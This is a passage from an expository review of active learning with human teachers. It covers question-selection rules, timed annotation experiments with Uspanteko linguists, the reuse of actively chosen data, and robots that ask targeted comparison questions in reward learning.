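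Such a prior can still be useful. The named dimensions in *From Weights to Words* came entirely from a language model, and they improved predictions of real people's moral choices more than the participants' own edits did. They will work less well for people whose reasons are unusual. Asking the language model again doesn't help, because language models tend to repeat their mistakes, as Zou and Liu found with priors for statistical models. For chatbot answers, the method's 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test those chatbot dimensions on people.

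Asking the teacher to approve the language model's suggestions involves her again, but her approval is weaker evidence than a reason she offers unprompted. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, so a teacher might also accept a plausible reason that had nothing to do with her choice. A system could check for this by occasionally including statements that contradict her choice. If she approves those as readily as the others, her approval is poor evidence of her reasons.

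## The record of active learning with human teachers

If reasons are worth a teacher's time mainly when several rules fit the teacher's choices equally well, the learner needs a way to find those cases. It also needs a way to find which labels and comparisons are worth requesting. According to Settles, the central hypothesis of active learning is that a learner allowed to choose its training examples will perform better with fewer of them. This would mainly save people's time, but most tests of the hypothesis have involved no people.

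### How a learner chooses its questions

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the learner requests a label for the case its current model predicts with the least confidence. For a yes-or-no label, that is the case whose predicted probability of "yes" is closest to 50%.

A second rule uses several models and asks about the case on which they disagree most. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, give an exact version for a teacher who calls an agent's actions good or bad:

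disagreement about a case = largest value of |f(case) − g(case)|

Here f and g are any two models that nearly agree on all the cases the learner has already asked about, and each gives the probability that the teacher will say "good".

The third rule calculates how much an answer would reduce the learner's uncertainty about which model is right:

expected information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the learner knew the right model

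Suppose the agronomist's software gives the bench rule a weight of 0.75 and the leaf rule 0.25, and she mislabels one plant in ten. The software can ask her to label one of two photographs. The first is so blurred that she would have to guess, so both rules give "diseased" a probability of 0.5. The second shows a spotted plant on the grey bench. The leaf rule gives "diseased" a probability of 0.9 and the bench rule gives it 0.1, so their weighted average is 0.3.

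| Rule | Blurred photograph | Spotted plant on the grey bench | Which it asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.88 bits | Blurred photograph |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.8 | Spotted plant |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.41 bits | Spotted plant |

Uncertainty sampling picks the useless question because it doesn't distinguish between what the model hasn't learned and what the teacher can't tell. The other two rules choose well here, but they can score the same question differently. If the leaf rule's weight were 0.01, the disagreement would still be 0.8, while the expected gain would fall to about 0.02 bits. A learner that uses expected gain and is confidently wrong therefore gives a low score to the question that would correct it.

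### Tests with stored labels

Researchers test selection rules cheaply by taking a collection that people have already labelled, hiding the labels and revealing each one when the learner asks for it. This setup leaves out the fatigue and changes of mind that affect human teachers, and it treats every question as taking the same effort to answer.

The measured benefit of active learning can depend on the unit used to count labelling effort. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) simulated the labelling of texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language, where each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, is labelled with its grammatical role. Uncertainty sampling reduced the average error by 7.9% relative to random selection when they counted clauses, but by only 4.6% when they counted morphemes, because it tends to pick long clauses, which take more work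 to label. In the same comparison on word labelling in four European languages, counting words, it reduced error by 2.5% for Danish, 2.2% for Dutch and 1.6% for English, but increased it slightly for Swedish.

Morphemes aren't a fair unit either if the chosen ones are harder to label. A method that halves the number of questions saves no time if each question takes twice as long. Baldridge and Palmer cite a 2008 study by Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland, which found that real annotation time varies between examples and between annotators. Taking this time into account could make active learning more effective, but predicting it was difficult. According to the dissertation *Semi-automated annotation and active learning for language documentation*, the time needed to label the same example also depends on the context in which the annotator meets it. An unusual clause may take a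 long time at first and much less after she has seen a hundred others.

### Two linguists and a stopwatch

Baldridge and Palmer then had two linguists provide the labels, instead of using stored ones, and timed every answer. One linguist, the expert, was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The other had field experience but had never worked on Uspanteko, so he used a dictionary.

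Both linguists worked under six conditions. The software selected clauses in their original order, at random or by its uncertainty about their labels, and either showed its suggested labels or didn't. Each linguist completed 56 rounds, labelling ten clauses per condition in each round so that practice would affect all the conditions equally. After every round, the software trained a new model for each condition.

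The table shows how much each approach reduced the model's average error over the first 12,500 seconds of annotation, about three and a half hours. The baseline is the same person annotating the texts in order without suggestions, which was the normal practice in such projects.

| Selection | Suggestions | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Uncertainty | No | 14.2% | 19.2% |
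| Original order | Yes | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random | Yes | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Uncertainty | Yes | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Uncertainty sampling clearly helped the expert, with or without suggestions, and it helped the non-expert when he saw no suggestions. When he saw suggestions, it worked worse for him than random selection did, either with suggestions or without them. The software's suggestions are least reliable on the clauses that uncertainty sampling selects, and someone new to the language will have trouble rejecting the wrong ones.

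Baldridge and Palmer conclude that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions. In their figures, uncertainty sampling without suggestions did about as well or slightly better, so uncertainty sampling may have been a problem only when combined with suggestions.

The clauses that active learning chose were also harder to label. Without suggestions, the expert's labels matched the original annotations for 69.9% of morphemes in random clauses and 61.2% in clauses the model was uncertain about. The non-expert's fell further, from 74.4% to 60.0%. His higher score on random clauses doesn't mean he knew more, because he took 8.0 seconds per morpheme on average while the expert took 4.1, and she had revised her analysis of the language since the original annotations. For example, she gave 8.65% of morphemes a new label for Spanish words, all of which counted as errors. When the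 same clause came up twice, she gave 88% of its morphemes the same label both times, and he did so for 82%.

A teacher's mistakes on the chosen questions can cancel the benefit of choosing them. In the example with two photographs, the question about the spotted plant yields 0.41 bits if the agronomist is right 90% of the time. If such plants are so unusual that she is right only 60% of the time, it yields about 0.02 bits, and a learner that still assumes 90% will give her answer far too much weight. Kong and Yang's guarantee about the number of questions requires the teacher to be better than chance by some fixed margin on every question, and that margin is likely to be smallest on hard cases.

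The experiment had only one person at each level of expertise, so it can't show how much of the difference came from expertise and how much from the two people's habits. Its models are also outdated, because they learned from a few hundred labelled clauses with no earlier training, whereas a modern language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text before anyone labels anything. The method of timing real people still applies, because counting morphemes would have given the wrong answer about the annotators. The non-expert's best condition appeared to beat the expert's by morpheme count, but the expert's was clearly better when measured by time.

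Settles reported more encouraging results with DUALIST, the system for labelling words and documents that he described in *Closing the Loop*. He wrote in the software's announcement, *DUALIST* (Settles, 2011), that it often reached 90% of the best known accuracy after a few minutes of human effort. The testers were five computer science researchers, so they probably understood what the software needed from them. DUALIST also combines chosen questions with labels on words and a training method that uses unlabelled documents, so its overall results don't show how much choosing the questions helped.

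### Data chosen for one model and used by another

Labelled data often outlast the model that people collected them for. Random examples suit any later model equally well, but examples chosen for one model reflect its weaknesses at the time, which a later model may not share.

David Lowell, Zachary Lipton and Byron Wallace tested active learning on text classification and on finding names in text in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019). They let one model choose the training data, then trained a different model on that data. The second model did not consistently do better than one trained on randomly chosen data. Even when the same model chose the data and learned from it, the gains varied between models and tasks. A team usually can't find out in advance which selection rule would work, because testing several rules would use up the labels that active learning is meant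 to save.

These were simulations with stored labels, so slow or mistaken annotators can't explain the disappointing results. The likely cause is that the chosen examples are a distorted sample. Suppose 5% of the agronomist's plants are diseased, and her software selects only plants near its boundary between healthy and diseased for her to label. Half of the plants she labels may be diseased. A later model trained on this sample as if it were typical will greatly overestimate the rate of disease, and its training data will include few of the plainly healthy plants that make up most of the collection.

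### After large language models

In *Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?* (2025), Julia Romberg, Christopher Schröder and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether active learning is still needed now that a language model can label many texts from a written instruction. The respondents expected human annotation to remain important and active learning to remain relevant. They named complicated setup, uncertain savings and poor tools as obstacles, which were much the same as those reported in a survey more than 15 years earlier. Baldridge and Palmer had cited that survey to explain why few annotation projects used active learning.

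The survey measures opinion, and people who answer a survey about active learning may like it more than most. Benchmarks with a good random baseline are better evidence. *nnActive* (2025), by Carsten Lüth, Jeremias Traub and colleagues, tested active learning for segmenting three-dimensional medical images, using four data sets with known masks. Most of a scan is background, so a patch selected at random often contains nothing to outline. Every active method did better than plain random selection, but none reliably did better than random selection that favoured patches containing the structures of interest.

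Much of the apparent benefit of intelligent questions therefore came from avoiding empty patches, which a much simpler rule can do. The best active method overall selected patches by uncertainty. It probably also required the most work from annotators, because uncertain patches tend to lie along complicated boundaries. The benchmark didn't have doctors draw masks on request, so it doesn't establish how much time any of the methods would save.

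For language models, the questions are usually pairs of answers to compare. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), by William Muldrew and colleagues, chose prompts and pairs according to the model's uncertainty about its answers and its confidence about which one was better. The model improved faster than it did with random pairs. However, GPT-4 judged the pairs instead of people, and it doesn't tire as people can when comparing many long, similar answers. Active selection also doesn't always help, since Christiano's disagreement rule sometimes did worse than random selection.

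### What people think of being questioned

A learner's questions affect the teacher as well as the learner. In a 2010 experiment by Maya Cakmak, Crystal Chao and Andrea Thomaz, 24 people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. In one mode the robot only listened. In others it asked a question every turn, asked only under certain conditions, or waited until the teacher invited a question. The robot learned better when it could ask. But teachers disliked constant questions, and some said they had stopped thinking about the lesson or lost track of what they were teaching.

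In interactive machine learning, a teacher who has lost track of what the robot has learned can't point out errors that the robot hasn't detected. If the teacher decides when to take questions, she can keep track, though she may not realise when a question would help.

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared requests for a label, requests for a demonstration and questions about features, such as whether a cup has to stay upright while the robot moves it. When people were learning a task, they asked mostly about features, and teachers tended to think the robot was smartest when it asked about features too. Such questions are harder to generate because the robot first needs a feature it can put into words.

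The form of the answer also affects how reliable it is. Gajos reports in *Beyond Feature Relevance* that people tend to be inconsistent when they rate options with numbers, unless the scale is well defined, and more reliable when they choose between two options. His Arnauld system, which learned users' preferences, therefore asked for comparisons. Once its questions no longer improved the model quickly, users could take over and direct the learning by criticising examples.

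People also give more information than the question asks for. In a preliminary study, Gajos had people choose between digital cameras and explain each choice in their own words. Some named a feature, the kind of answer most systems are designed for. Others gave a threshold ("one is too cheap, the other too expensive"), a trade-off, or a condition under which they would have chosen the other camera. Adding such details to the training data improved predictions modestly but consistently.

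### When the teacher chooses the examples

Arnauld's handover assumes that a person can pick useful examples. In theory, a teacher who knows the right answer has a large advantage over a learner that has to search for it. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021), the learner asks its question and the teacher adds a second example, such as a similar case with a different label. An ideal teacher who can pick any example greatly reduces the number of rounds in some problems. But a teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most wrong rules can do badly, sometimes worse than the learner would have done alone, because each added example changes what the learner asks next. A human teacher would find it even harder to plan around the learner's future questions.

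Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, also let the teacher choose the environments. Their method first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then picks informative feedback within them that takes little effort to give. This helps when two features always occur together in one environment, so no question asked there can separate them. With the same budget, the method produced better behaviour in new environments than spreading the feedback uniformly.

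They also found that the best kind of feedback depends on how much the teacher can give. In one small environment with a limit of five items, demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards the most, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons did. The calculations require a teacher that knows the reward function and can work out which rewards each item would rule out, so the results are a standard for people to aim at rather than a forecast of how they would teach.

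### Aiming comparisons at what is still unresolved

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) both choose what the robot asks and tell the person what to think about when she answers.

Their robot starts with demonstrations. Suppose someone shows it how to carry a mug of coffee, taking care to avoid a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. An earlier method detects from the demonstrations that she handled distance to the laptop well and distance to the person poorly, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task, such as distance to an apple. The robot then builds its prior separately for each group:

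- For well-taught features, it keeps the weights it inferred from the demonstrations.
- For poorly taught features, it discards what it inferred and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it expects weights close to zero.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about distance to the person. The robot chooses the comparison with the largest expected information gain, so it will pick two recordings that differ in that distance. A standard active learner starts from everything it inferred from the demonstrations, including the misleading part, and has to use its first questions to correct that part.

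The robot also says which feature it is unsure about and asks her to concentrate on it. To interpret her answer, it uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an attention value β for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sum over features of β × weight × (A's value − B's value)))

If she ignores a feature, its β is zero and it drops out of the sum. Suppose both distances have a weight of 1, and recording A is two units better than B for the laptop and one unit worse for the person. If she considers both, with β at 1, A scores one point higher and she chooses it 73% of the time, compared with 27% if she considers only the person, as the robot asked. A learner that ignored which features she considered would take her choice of B as evidence that she cares less about the laptop than she does.

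In simulations with two robot tasks, the new prior led to rewards 13.0% higher than those from standard active learning after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one configuration. When only one feature was unresolved, directing the person's attention caused performance to peak early and then decline, because the answers gave the robot no information about how to balance that feature against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as features are resolved, but leave this to future work.

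Only 12 people tested the method. Each answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions: with the new prior, with the request to concentrate on a feature, with both, and with neither. The prior and the request each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. The request also made questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer the conditions that included it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked weighing up the features without help.

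The conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants the four objectives and showed them good recordings, so participants didn't have to work out their own preferences. They also gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features. In the simulations, where the robot had to identify these features itself, it sometimes discarded what it had learned about a well-taught one. The study therefore supports the robot's way of asking questions, but doesn't show whether the robot can identify what a real teacher neglected. Participants also didn't answer random comparisons, so the study can't show how much they gained from active selection itself.

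### When random selection does as well

Choosing questions helps most when random ones would usually be uninformative. If one plant in 100 is diseased, 200 random photographs contain two diseased plants on average, and a learner that can find likely candidates will make much better use of the agronomist's time. But *nnActive* suggests first trying a simple change to random sampling, such as drawing more heavily from the photographs with brown leaves. Choosing questions is also promising when a competent teacher can still answer them, as Baldridge and Palmer's expert could, or when the learner can tell what earlier teaching left unresolved.

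Random selection is a sensible default when labels are cheap, when annotators are new to the subject and rely on the software's suggestions, or when later models will reuse the data. A project that chooses its training questions still needs some random ones to test the software. If the software gets 95% of all plants right but only 60% of those near its decision boundary, a test on photographs chosen from near that boundary will badly underestimate its accuracy.

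A short timed trial can settle many of the remaining cases. If chosen questions take 50% longer to answer, choosing them saves time only if it reduces the number needed by more than a third. Baldridge and Palmer suggest comparing annotators with one another during the project and giving fewer chosen questions to anyone who becomes too slow or inaccurate.
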